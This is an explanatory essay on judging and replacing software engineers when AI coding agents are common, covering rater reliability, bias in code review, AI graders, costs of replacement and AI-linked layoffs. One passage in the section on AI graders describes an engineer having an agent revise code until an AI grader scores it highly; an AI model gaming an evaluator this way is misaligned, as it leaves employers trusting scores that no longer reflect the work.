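Most employers won't make the effort to trace every repair to an engineer's changes for a year, so they usually ask someone who has worked with the engineer. A manager can give credit for things that no count includes, such as a design mistake the engineer prevented. Much of the other evidence also depends on ratings, because most validity figures for tests and interviews came from comparing results with supervisors' opinions. But a rating depends on who gives it, and AI has weakened some of the cues that raters use.

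### How far supervisors agree

One way to check ratings is to have two supervisors rate the same person. *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings* (Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt, 1996) combined studies that did this and found an average correlation of 0.52 between the two supervisors' ratings of overall performance. Colleagues agreed with each other less than supervisors did. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) used 132 samples and found a higher average correlation, 0.65. The average was 0.57 for managerial jobs and 0.68 for other jobs, so 0.68 is probably the better guide for most engineers.

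If supervisors agreed only because they had seen the same performance, one supervisor's rating would identify the better of two randomly chosen engineers 81% of the time at a reliability of 0.68, and 76% of the time at 0.52. In practice, supervisors may also agree because they like confident speakers or have heard each other's opinions, which makes their ratings more reliable but no more valid.

Other research found that ratings depend more on the rater than on the person rated. Scullen, Mount and Goff (2000), in *Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings*, analysed two groups of more than 2,000 managers each. Every manager received ratings from two bosses, two peers and two subordinates, and also rated themselves. The raters' individual tendencies, such as being generous or strict, accounted for 62% of the variation in ratings in one group and 53% in the other. The performance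 of the person rated accounted for 21% and 25%.

Those shares imply much less agreement than 0.52. Part of the reason may be that everyone rated was a manager, and that the raters scored particular skills to help people develop. The difference matters to an employer who wants to average several ratings. The Spearman–Brown formula gives these reliabilities:

| Reliability of one rating | 1 rater | 2 raters | 4 raters | 12 raters |
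|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

An employer who wants a reliability of 0.8 therefore needs two raters if the most favourable figure is right, and twelve if the least favourable one is. Few engineers have twelve colleagues who know their work well.

Psychologists also dispute whether all disagreement between raters is error. One manager at the billing company might see the senior engineer design new features, while another sees her repair failures at night. If she is excellent at design but slow at repairs, they will give her different ratings and both will be right. Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues, in *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability*, attribute more than 49% of the variation in supervisors' ratings to raters, but argue that some of it could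 be useful information of this kind. They could not measure how much, so they used an estimate from research on assessment centres, where trained observers watch candidates do exercises. They also cite provisional estimates of about 0.8 for the agreement between two raters who watch the same work at the same time.

The billing company should have the same managers rate both engineers, preferably on work that all of those managers have seen. If different managers rate them, the weaker engineer can get the higher rating because his manager is more generous. A manager who is afraid of losing an engineer to another team might also praise him less in public, or rate him higher to get him a raise.

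### How engineers rate themselves

Engineers know their own work best, but they see little of other engineers' work. *Self-Other Agreement in Job Performance Ratings*, which covered 37,752 people across many occupations, found a correlation of only 0.22 between self-ratings and supervisors' ratings, or 0.34 after a statistical correction.

Software engineers may be poor judges of their own productivity. For *Ongoing Research on Software Engineering Productivity* (Obstbaum and Denisov-Blanch, 2024), Stanford researchers asked 43 engineers to rate their productivity over the past year from 0 to 100, relative to engineers worldwide. The researchers compared these ratings with their own model's measurements of the engineers' code and found a correlation of 0.17. The engineers missed their measured position by about 30 percentile points, and only one in three came within a quartile of it.

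If the engineers' true positions were spread evenly over the scale, random guesses would miss by about 33 points on average, and putting every engineer at 50 would miss by 25. The self-ratings were therefore close to useless as measurements of output, at least as the model defines it. But the model measures only code, so if an engineer spent the year on design and reviews, her self-rating could have been more accurate than the model's rating. With 43 people, the true correlation could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.45.

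### Ratings of identical code

Raters can also judge the same work differently depending on what they are told about its author. Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, showed the same Python code to 1,026 engineers at a large technology company. They told some reviewers that the author had used AI and others that the author had not, and they varied whether the author was described as a man or a woman.

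According to *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools* (Çıtak, 2025), the average competence rating of the code's author fell from 6.80 to 6.18 on an 11-point scale when reviewers believed the author had used AI. Ratings of the code itself barely differed, at 7.02 and 6.90. Competence ratings fell by 0.83 points for women and 0.41 for men.

Some fall in ratings could be reasonable, because good code is weaker evidence that the engineer is good if an agent may have written most of it, and a careful reviewer would move the rating towards the average. This does not explain why the same information lowered women's ratings twice as much as men's. Reviewers did think that women had contributed less to the AI-assisted work (35%, compared with 40% for men), but adjusting for this did not remove the difference.

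The penalty came from reviewers who did not use AI, who rated AI users 0.90 points lower. Reviewers who used AI made no significant distinction. Men who did not use AI rated women 1.79 points lower if the women had used it. Only 41% of the company's engineers had tried its AI assistant within a year, so a lot of reviewers had never used it.

Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, ran a similar test at Microsoft, where 98% of the participants used AI to write code. In October and November 2025, 447 engineers each reviewed the same four pieces of code. For each piece, the researchers varied the author's job title and a sentence stating whether the author had used AI. The sentence had no detectable effect on ratings of the code or its author, and the results rule out an average penalty as large as the earlier one. The researchers did not check whether each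 reviewer had read the sentence, so some may have missed it.

The Microsoft result is probably the better guide to most teams now that nine in ten developers use agents every week. But it does not show whether women are still penalized more than men, because the supposed authors' names and pictures did not reveal their gender.

Job titles did affect the ratings. For the same code, reviewers rated an engineer's competence 0.18 standard deviations lower when the title was junior engineer rather than principal engineer, a very senior grade. They also thought the junior engineer's code was less readable and less secure. Their hiring recommendations did not differ significantly by title.

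Job titles seem to matter in ordinary code reviews too. Butler and colleagues cite an analysis of more than two million code reviews at Google, in which the odds of meeting strong resistance from reviewers were 62% lower for senior engineers than for junior ones. By a rough calculation, the kind of bias in their experiment could explain a third of that difference. If the billing company's managers know which of its two engineers is senior, they may prefer her version of the refund feature partly because she is senior.

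### What happens to honest disclosure

An engineer who expects a penalty for using AI has a reason to hide it or avoid using it. Çıtak reports a survey of 919 engineers at the company in the first experiment. Of those who expected almost no penalty, 61% had used the AI assistant, compared with 33% of those who expected a large one. Freelancers may also have a reason to hide AI use, since they depend on clients' reviews. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026) describes research in which many workers hid their AI use because they worried about how others would judge them.

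Other employers give engineers a reason to exaggerate how much they rely on AI. The Pragmatic Engineer has reported that Meta and Uber tracked token use in performance reviews. An engineer can feel pressure both to exaggerate and to hide her AI use if an executive rewards it but the colleagues who review her code think less of her for it. Safety rules can also discourage honesty. After a rise in outages caused by AI agents, Amazon's retail business began to require a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes by junior engineers. The rule may well prevent failures, but junior engineers can avoid waiting for approval by not disclosing that they used AI.

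When engineers hide their AI use, what they say about it is a poor basis for comparing them. Suppose 90 of a company's 100 engineers use agents, but only 45 admit it. Of the 55 who say they work without AI, 45 actually use it. A manager who gives those 55 extra credit for unaided work will mostly be rewarding people for hiding their AI use. Employers can get more honest answers if they ask about AI use to learn how the work was done and keep the answers out of ratings and pay.

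### What changes when raters meet the person

Interviewers judge the person along with the code. In *Decoding Gender Bias*, Amer, Craig and Van Effenterre (2024) studied 60,000 practice interviews from 2015 to 2018 on a website where software engineers interviewed each other by video. Women's ratings averaged 12% of a standard deviation lower than men's for code quality and problem solving, but were no lower for communication.

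In 2017 the website introduced automated tests of whether each program ran and gave the right answers. Differences in test results explained only about half of the gap in ratings. The tests were a useful measure, since engineers who scored at the 75th percentile went on to jobs that paid an estimated 4.5% more than the jobs of those at the 25th.

The website gave some pairs access to the tests earlier than others, partly at random, so the researchers could check whether better information made ratings fairer. Everyone's ratings rose, but the gap between men and women did not shrink. The researchers then had computer science students rate 456 programs from the website without meeting the people who wrote them. Women's programs did not receive lower ratings, whether the students saw the author's first name or only initials.

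Amer and colleagues conclude that the gap arose from personal interaction. It was wider in longer sessions and about twice as wide among interviewers who had studied in places with stronger unconscious associations between science and men. Worse code probably doesn't explain the original gap, although the students were not the original interviewers and the experiment could have missed a small difference.

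A gap of this size has little effect on one comparison. A man would get a higher rating than an equally good woman about 53% of the time. But the gap favours men in every round, and averaging ratings from more interviewers with the same bias will not remove it.

The students' ratings are hard to reconcile with the experiment by Acar and colleagues, in which reviewers never met the code's author but still rated women as less competent. The results may differ because the students rated only the programs, while the reviewers in the experiment also rated the author. An employer may therefore get fairer answers by asking a reviewer what is wrong with the code than by asking how good its author is.

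### When the manager cannot read code

A manager who cannot read code has to judge engineers by other signs, such as who explains a problem fluently, who sounds sure of the answer, who finishes first and whose demonstrations go well. These signs were never perfect, but some used to require knowledge or work. An AI agent can now write a clear account of an outage for an engineer who does not know what caused it, and it can build a customer demonstration within a day.

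Suppose half of the features engineers demonstrate are ready for customers, and that before agents, 90% of the ready features and 30% of the others looked good in a demonstration. A feature that looked good then had a 75% chance of being ready. If agents raise those figures to 95% and 85%, the chance falls to 53%, barely above the 50% a manager could assume without watching the demonstration.

Someone else may have to do the work that a demonstration leaves out. Scientific American reports that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, noted that engineers can end up helping colleagues with incomplete software those colleagues made with AI. A manager who saw only the demonstration will credit the colleague who gave it and wonder why the engineer who finished the feature has fallen behind on her own work.

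Speed is misleading for the same reason, and asking engineers how fast they were isn't reliable either. The developers METR timed believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Adding a second manager who cannot read code helps little, because both managers will watch the same demonstration. They may agree completely, but they will be rating how well the engineer presents.

Such a manager can still compare what engineers predict with what happens. Before each release, the billing company's manager could ask both engineers what is most likely to go wrong, how they would notice and how long a repair would take. An agent can also write convincing answers to these questions, so the manager would have to keep the answers and check them against the next year's failures. He would also need to know who repaired each failure, and he depends on engineers who can read the code to tell him.

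### Getting better ratings from people

An outside expert can supply the missing technical knowledge and has no stake in the team's politics, but does not know which rules change every year or what the customers asked for. Outside experts are also expensive, and in the Stanford research a single expert's opinion of maintainability was very unreliable.

A panel of experts can do better if its members form their own opinions before they hear anyone else's. *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies* (2026) used the Delphi method with senior engineers, who worked anonymously through three rounds. In every round they summarised what each piece of code did, judged how easy it was to understand and ranked the pieces. They then saw a summary of everyone's answers and could revise their own. Anonymity makes people less likely to follow the most senior member. They may still move towards the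 majority when it is wrong, so an employer should keep the first-round answers, which are the only independent ones.

Hiding the author's name and title would remove the bias that Butler and colleagues found, and hiding the tool would protect engineers who are honest about using AI. In a small team, though, everyone may know who was working on refunds. Blind reviewers also cannot judge how much of the code the engineer understood or decided. The billing company could have someone rate the code blind, then question the engineer about it and record a second rating separately.

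Written criteria help raters look for the same things. For refunds, they could include whether the new code reuses the existing tax calculation and what happens when a clinic cancels an invoice. Broad headings such as "teamwork" and "technical skill" are less useful. Jackson and colleagues found that differences between such headings accounted for only 1% to 11% of the variation in supervisors' ratings. A form with ten headings may therefore record a manager's general opinion ten times. However, engineers who know the specific criteria can satisfy them and neglect everything else.

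If raters judge independently, using several of them reduces the effect of one person's generosity or strictness, as the table of reliabilities shows. It does not correct a bias that they all share, and each extra rater has to take time from other work. For two engineers who do similar jobs, a reasonable compromise might be to have three colleagues each rate the same small sample of both engineers' code changes, with names removed, by answering specific questions.

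### AI systems as graders

An AI system can read every change an engineer makes and apply the same criteria each time, and it costs less than any panel. The evidence that it judges well comes mostly from narrow tasks. In *Fidelity Probes for Specification–Code Alignment* (2026), an AI judge and a human expert each gave 120 verdicts on whether code matched a written specification. They agreed 78% of the time for the first version of the documents and 91% for the final one.

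The 91% is less impressive than it looks, because one kind of verdict was so common that the two would often have agreed by chance. Researchers correct for this with a measure called kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here chance agreement was 0.74, so kappa was (0.91 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.65, where 1 would be perfect agreement. That is good enough to help find defects, but it is weak support for ranking engineers, because code can match a specification and still be hard to maintain, and the specification may require the wrong thing. The automated model in *Predicting Expert Evaluations in Software Code Reviews* also did well on a narrow task, estimating how many hours a change would take to write.

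Newer AI systems may judge code better, but they can only use the information they receive, and much of an engineer's work isn't visible in the code. They may also favour code from certain AI models, as AI evaluators did with application letters.

People may behave differently when they know AI will judge them. In *When an AI Judges Your Work* (2026), participants assessed by AI were twice as likely as those assessed by humans to paste text into their answers, a sign of outside help. An engineer could go further and have an agent revise each change until the AI grader gives it a high score. The employer would then need to have people rate a random sample of changes without seeing the AI scores, and check whether the two sets of scores still agree.

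The European Union's AI Act treats AI systems meant to monitor and evaluate workers' performance as high-risk. As adopted in 2024, it requires employers to tell workers before using such systems and to assign competent people to oversee them. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Some systems already on the market will also get a grace period, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

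Lewis Silkin also notes that not all AI systems used in employment count as high-risk. A tool that only looks for bugs in pull requests probably wouldn't. If the billing company operated in the EU and added up the tool's findings for each engineer to decide whom to keep, it would probably be using AI to evaluate workers. Even before the new duties apply, the company would have to follow existing data protection and discrimination laws.

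## Deciding whether to replace one engineer with another or with AI

The billing company eventually has to weigh its engineers' output against their cost, however it rates them. Suppose it hired the senior engineer and, two years later, considers replacing her with the mid-level engineer, who is still available. She costs $250,000 a year, and the company knows from her work that she produces $340,000. He would cost $170,000, and a test suggests he would produce $300,000.

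If the company trusts the test, he would bring in $130,000 a year more than he costs, while she brings in $90,000 more, so replacing her would gain the company $40,000 a year. Few companies could value anyone's work so exactly, but invented numbers make it easier to see how large an error would have to be to change the decision.

### Correcting for an unreliable test

Suppose engineers at his level produce $260,000 a year on average, with a standard deviation of $40,000, and the test has a reliability of 0.4. Someone can score $300,000 by being unusually good or by being ordinary and having a lucky day. Ordinary engineers are more common, so the best estimate of his output lies between his score and the average for his group:

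expected output = group average + reliability × (score − group average)

This gives $260,000 + 0.4 × $40,000, or $276,000. He would then bring in $106,000 more than he costs, and replacing her would gain $16,000 a year instead of $40,000.

His true output could still be well above or below $276,000. If ability and luck follow bell curves, the remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of $40,000 × √(1 − 0.4), or about $31,000. Replacing her pays off if he produces more than $260,000. There is about a 70% chance that he will, so on this evidence the company should choose him.

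The result depends on which group the company compares him with. If engineers with his background averaged $230,000, his expected output at the same score would be $258,000, and the company should keep her. A small company may have hired too few engineers with his background to know their average.

One-off costs also matter more after the correction. If recruiting him and teaching him the system costs $40,000, the company needs two and a half years to recover the money at $16,000 a year, rather than one year under the uncorrected figures.

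### Errors that more testing cannot remove

If his work costs $30,000 a year more than hers for colleagues to review and repair, because of faults like the copied tax calculation, the decision is reversed. The test does not measure this cost.

| | Senior engineer | Mid-level, score at face value | Mid-level, corrected score | Mid-level, corrected score and hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | $340,000 | $300,000 | $276,000 | $276,000 |
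| Extra review and repair | – | – | – | −$30,000 |
| Cost of employing them | −$250,000 | −$170,000 | −$170,000 | −$170,000 |
| Gain to the company | $90,000 | $130,000 | $106,000 | $76,000 |

Replacement is a mistake if its hidden cost exceeds $16,000 a year. If an hour of a colleague's time is worth $100, that is 160 hours, or a little over three hours a week across the whole team, which most companies would not notice.

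The company could give him more tests, but these would only reduce noise, meaning errors that vary by chance. Fourteen tests like the first would raise the reliability to about 0.9. If the estimate of his output stayed at $276,000, the company would become 90% sure that replacing her was right. But if every test missed the same $30,000, the true chance that replacing her was right would be only 13%.

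An error that is in the same direction every time is a bias, and the company can find it only with a different kind of evidence, such as a record of who repaired each engineer's changes. The test can also be biased against the cheaper engineer. If he had never seen a billing system before, the test may have understated what he would produce after a few months. The company therefore can't correct for bias by always subtracting something from his score.

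### When pay cannot follow ability

A company that cannot tell which of its engineers are better may end up paying them all the same. George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) explains the danger using second-hand cars. Buyers who cannot recognise a good car will offer only the price of an average one, so owners of good cars keep them. The average quality of the cars for sale then falls and buyers offer less, which drives out the next-best cars too.

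Suppose four engineers produce $200,000, $240,000, $280,000 and $320,000 a year. Each could earn 90% of that elsewhere, from clients or former colleagues who know their work. An employer that can't tell them apart pays each the average, $260,000. The best engineer could earn $288,000 elsewhere, so she leaves. The remaining three produce $240,000 on average, so the employer lowers pay to that, and the engineer who could earn $252,000 elsewhere leaves too. The last two produce $220,000 on average and could earn at most $216,000 elsewhere, so they stay. The employer has lost its two best engineers. If it had known who the best one was, it could have paid her between $288,000 and $320,000 and still gained by keeping her.

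Real employers seldom cut salaries like this, and people stay in jobs for other reasons, such as their colleagues or their children's school. The argument also holds only if other employers can recognise good engineers. If AI makes ability equally hard to see everywhere, those engineers will have no better offer to accept. None of the studies described so far measured whether able engineers are leaving for this reason. Still, if the billing company replaces its senior engineer on weak evidence, her best colleagues may conclude that it won't pay for skill and look for an employer that will.

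### Keeping an engineer whose advantage has gone

The opposite mistake is to keep paying extra for an engineer whose advantage no longer covers the difference. Suppose a better agent raises his expected output from $276,000 to $320,000 and hers from $340,000 to $350,000. He would bring in $150,000 more than he costs and she would bring in $100,000 more than she costs, so the company would lose $50,000 a year by keeping her instead of him.

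Wrongly keeping her is harder to notice than wrongly replacing her, because nothing breaks and the company only misses a gain it never knew about. If it wrongly replaces her, clinics eventually complain about refunds. Her salary reflects what employers believed about her before agents were common, and her title may improve her ratings, as senior titles did in the Microsoft experiment. She may also have earned her reputation by repairing failures that have since become rare.

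The company should therefore test her as well as him whenever the agent changes. If she does worse than expected, it could first ask why. She may need a month to learn the agent, or she may be worth more on harder work than on tasks that the agent has made easy.

### How much agents can do without an engineer

Agents now finish enough work alone that an employer can reasonably ask whether it needs as many engineers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines the company's researchers and their coding agents. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

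Success depended heavily on the kind of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so better agents may not explain all of the rise since March. But an employer that tried agents in March and found them inadequate would have had good reason to try again by October.

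A 46% success rate does not mean that an employer can do without 46% of its engineers, since someone has to find out which results are good. If an engineer checks every result and redoes the failures by hand, then

share of time saved = success rate − (time to check a task / time to do it by hand)

Suppose a task takes an engineer three hours by hand, and checking an agent's attempt takes 20 minutes, or 11% as long. If the engineer checks every attempt and redoes the failures by hand, an agent that succeeds on 46% of tasks saves 35% of the engineer's hours. An agent that succeeds on 79% saves 68%, and one that succeeds on 25% saves 14%.

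It is pessimistic to assume that an engineer must redo every failed task from scratch, since one remark is often enough to correct the agent. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over six months needed at least one human intervention. Agents can therefore be useful on far more tasks than they finish alone, but only if someone who knows when to intervene is watching.

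The remaining tasks also tend to be the ones that agents cannot do. If a team of ten spent all its time on tasks like those in the middle case, agents would free about three and a half engineers' worth of hours. The company might then be able to spare people who mainly did routine work, but need its most expensive engineers for the rest.

Other evidence suggests that small teams with agents can sometimes do the coding of much larger ones. The research group Epoch AI had three AI models estimate how long one experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each change merged into Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In a small but growing share of cases, the changes one person contributed in a day would have taken that engineer more than 24 hours. These estimates measure the effort needed to write the code, which may be worth less than that effort suggests. People who work on a coding agent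 are also probably unusually good at using one.

EconoTimes reports that the median OpenAI researcher would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep their AI agents. The researchers were answering a hypothetical question, though, and didn't have to work in a smaller team.

Agents can also cost more than people. In October, the median OpenAI researcher's agents used $2,400 a day at list prices. Over 230 working days, that would be $552,000, more than twice what the billing company pays its senior engineer. OpenAI presumably pays less than list price for its own models, and few engineers elsewhere use so much. But even an engineer who spent Uber's cap of $1,500 a month would spend $18,000 a year on tokens. If the mid-level engineer needed $18,000 more in tokens than the senior engineer, and the company hadn't included that in his cost, it would wipe out his $16,000 advantage.

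### Cuts that came before the results

A survey of executives in *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential—Not Its Performance* (Davenport and Srinivasan, 2026) suggests that many companies are cutting staff because of what AI might soon be able to do, without waiting to learn what agents can do for them. Of 1,006 executives, 39% said they had made low to moderate cuts in anticipation of AI and 21% had made large ones, while another 29% were hiring fewer people (The Work Forward, *The Self-Fulfilling AI Layoff Prophecy*).

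AI can replace roles at many companies while eliminating only a small share of jobs. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 734 financial executives in the United States near the end of 2025. Half said AI would replace no roles at their company, 44% named some that it would replace, and the rest were unsure. Their answers implied a loss of about 502,000 jobs to AI in 2026 (95% interval 262,000 to 741,000), or less than 0.4% of the workforce. Executives at large companies expected job cuts, while those at small companies expected slight job growth.

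The executives planned mainly for cuts outside software engineering. They expected routine clerical work to shrink and skilled technical work, which includes engineering, to grow, mostly at small companies. Large companies planned to hold technical jobs steady, according to *CFOs admit privately that AI layoffs will be 9x higher this year* (Angelo, 2026). But the executives answered before the improvements in agents that OpenAI measured between March and October, and they may have changed their plans since.

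They also believed that AI had raised productivity by more than their companies' revenue and employment implied. Baslandze and colleagues think this is probably because revenue takes time to arrive and does not yet reflect better quality. That may well be right, but a company that cuts staff as soon as it seems more productive does so before the gain has reached its revenue.

Companies that profit from AI do not seem to cut staff more often than those that don't. *AI isn’t paying off in the way companies think* (Angelo, 2026) describes a survey by the research firm Gartner of 350 executives at companies with at least $1 billion in annual revenue. Of those whose companies had tried AI or other autonomous technology, 80% reported job cuts. The rate was nearly the same whether returns were high or low, and the companies with the largest gains were using AI to make their staff more productive.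 The cuts may still have helped, since some companies with poor returns may have cut jobs because they needed the money, and might have done even worse otherwise.

Layoffs can also affect the people who stay. The business professor Mark Ma (2026), in *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity*, reports that employees' reviews of their companies became much more negative about AI after layoffs that the companies attributed to it. Companies whose employees were more positive about AI also tended to be more productive, although poor performance could make staff unhappy as well as result from their unhappiness. Share prices barely moved on average when companies announced such layoffs. If six colleagues at the billing company each produce $300,000 a year and lose 1% of that to worry about their own jobs, the company loses $18,000, which is more than it expected to gain.

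### Companies that hired people back

Several surveys report that employers soon regretted AI layoffs, but the firms that run these surveys often sell services related to layoffs or hiring. Careerminds, for example, sells outplacement, which helps people who have lost their jobs. HCAMag's *Businesses rush to rehire staff after regretted AI-driven cuts* describes Careerminds' February 2026 survey of 600 human resources professionals who had made layoffs in the past year. Among organisations that had cut jobs because of AI, 33% had since refilled between a quarter and half of those jobs, and 36% had refilled more than half. Only 21% of respondents said AI had fully replaced the roles without problems, though 66% said it had successfully replaced some.

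A survey by Robert Half, a staffing firm that earns money when employers hire, found much less rehiring. TechSpot reports that about 29% of the companies surveyed had rehired for exactly the same roles, or 32% in technology. The figures are too far apart to give a reliable rate. Rehiring is also an imperfect sign that the cuts were a mistake, because a company that refills a third of the jobs it cut may still have saved money, and the cuts may have harmed a company that refills none.

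Even the number of AI layoffs is uncertain. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, another outplacement firm, had counted 49,135 so far in 2026 when Angelo wrote in May, but such counts depend on the reasons employers give. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that some companies blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway.

Ford is the best-known company to have turned back to experienced people, although these engineers work on vehicles, not software. According to Rogelberg (2026), in *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers*, it hired 350 veteran engineers over three years to train junior staff and improve AI tools that were not working well. They also run weekly design reviews to find faults before production. Charles Poon, a Ford vice-president, said that experienced workers had left before they could pass on what they knew, so the AI tools worked from poor information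 and made weak designs worse (Stan, 2026, *Ford rehired 350 engineers to fix what its AI systems got wrong*).

Ford added 350 veteran engineers through "internal promotions or new talent", according to a company statement that Rosenholtz printed in *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short*. Some of them were former employees, but headlines suggested that Ford had replaced all 350 with AI and then begged them to return. Ford still uses AI cameras to inspect vehicles in 33 plants.

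Ford rose from tenth to first among mainstream brands in JD Power's survey of initial quality within a year. It had reorganised its engineering and quality teams in 2023, so the veterans may be only partly responsible for the improvement. Ford still expected more than $1 billion in warranty and material costs in 2026. Its chief operating officer described these costs as a lagging measure, since they come from vehicles that Ford designed and sold earlier. Similarly, a software company that loses its experienced engineers could appear to do well for a year or two because it is still relying on work they did before they left.

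### The dispute over entry-level hiring

The billing company is thinking of replacing an expensive engineer with a cheaper one who uses AI. National employment data suggest that, if AI is having an effect, employers are mostly doing the opposite, keeping experienced people and hiring fewer beginners.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found no widespread loss of jobs in payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI, which include software development, was 19% lower than it would have been had it kept pace with employment in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The 19% is a relative gap, so it does not mean that a fifth of young engineers lost their jobs.

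Economists disagree about whether AI caused the gap. Companies hired heavily when interest rates were low and cut back when they rose, which could have hurt young engineers even without AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that interest rates affect overall employment but do not explain well why entry-level hiring fell so much more in jobs exposed to AI. Noahpinion's *AI and jobs, again* points out that the economists Eckhardt and Goldschlag had made a similar comparison of more and less exposed workers shortly before and reached a very different result.

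Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of the trends began before generative AI, and that the pattern is stronger in their payroll data than in national surveys. They call their findings early indicators and do not claim to have shown cause and effect.

Even if AI is the cause, the gap does not prove that one experienced engineer with an agent does the work of two beginners. Employers may be acting on the same expectations that led others to cut staff early, and it is easier to stop hiring than to dismiss people. They may also be leaving themselves short of senior engineers in the 2030s, because today's beginners would fill those roles and each employer has a reason to let somebody else train them.

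### Making the change in stages

An employer that cannot tell in advance whether a replacement will work can try the change on a small scale. A third of the respondents in the Careerminds survey said that being able to test changes before committing would have made a significant difference. In many countries, an employer cannot dismiss someone just because a cheaper person is available. The billing company may therefore be able to replace its engineer only when she moves to another job or her role really changes.

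Hoque, Davenport and Scade, in *AI Transformation Requires Redesigning Work, Not Cutting Roles*, recommend starting with the work instead of a headcount target. The billing company would list what its senior engineer does, including the reviews and late-night repairs that appear under other people's names, and then decide who or what could take over each task. An agent may be able to monitor the payment logs, and the mid-level engineer could build new features, but perhaps only the senior engineer can repair a failed payment run for now.

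Before changing anything, the company should write down what it will measure and which result would make it stop. It could count the features that clinics actually use, the hours colleagues spend on review and repair, and the failures that reach customers. By the break-even calculation, more than about three extra hours of review and repair a week would cancel the expected gain, so that can serve as a limit. If the company chooses its measures only at the end, an executive who has promised a saving can usually find one that improved.

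A company with several teams should replace engineers in only some of them, preferably chosen at random. Suppose every team also receives a new agent, which raises repairs from 20 hours a month to 30 in the teams that kept their senior engineers. If repairs rise from 20 hours to 35 in the teams that replaced one, the replacement accounts for only about 5 of the 15 extra hours. With one team of each kind, a difference of 5 hours could easily be due to chance. The billing company has only one team, so it would have to rely on its records from the previous year and on giving both engineers some of the same tasks, which is weaker evidence.

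The trial also has to last long enough for defects to appear. The copied tax calculation did no harm for eight months, so the company would have missed the defect in a three-month trial. A year is a better minimum for a billing system, since it is more likely to include a change in the tax rules. The company can find some failures sooner by changing a tax rate in a copy of the system, or by breaking payments in that copy and seeing who can repair them when the agent cannot.

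A long trial is not always worth the money. If the company has only enough work for one engineer, each month of paying him alongside her costs about $14,000, nearly all it expects to gain in a year. Suppose the company thinks there is a 50% chance of the hidden $30,000 cost. Replacing her without a trial then gains $1,000 a year on average. If a trial showed for certain whether the hidden cost existed, the company would replace her only when it didn't, and the average gain would be $8,000. The trial is worth the difference, $7,000 a year for one engineer, which barely covers two weeks of paying both. For a company considering the same change in fifty jobs, it is worth $350,000 a year. A small company that expects only a narrow gain and doesn't have work for both engineers may do best to keep the one it has.

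During the trial, the company needs to be able to reverse the replacement. Instead of dismissing the senior engineer, it could move her to another project and have her answer questions and review the riskiest changes, counting those hours as a cost of the replacement. She should also explain the system to her successor while both are there. According to Poon, Ford's departing workers had no chance to do this. If she leaves anyway, the company could pay her to be on call for a few days a month, but this will only work for a while, because she will take on other work and the system will change until she no longer knows it.

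If agents are taking over the work, the company also has to keep enough people who can run and repair the system by hand, and those people need practice. The AI supplier could raise its prices or withdraw the model, and a new version may fail at tasks the old one did well. The person who promised the saving should not be the one who decides whether to reverse the change.
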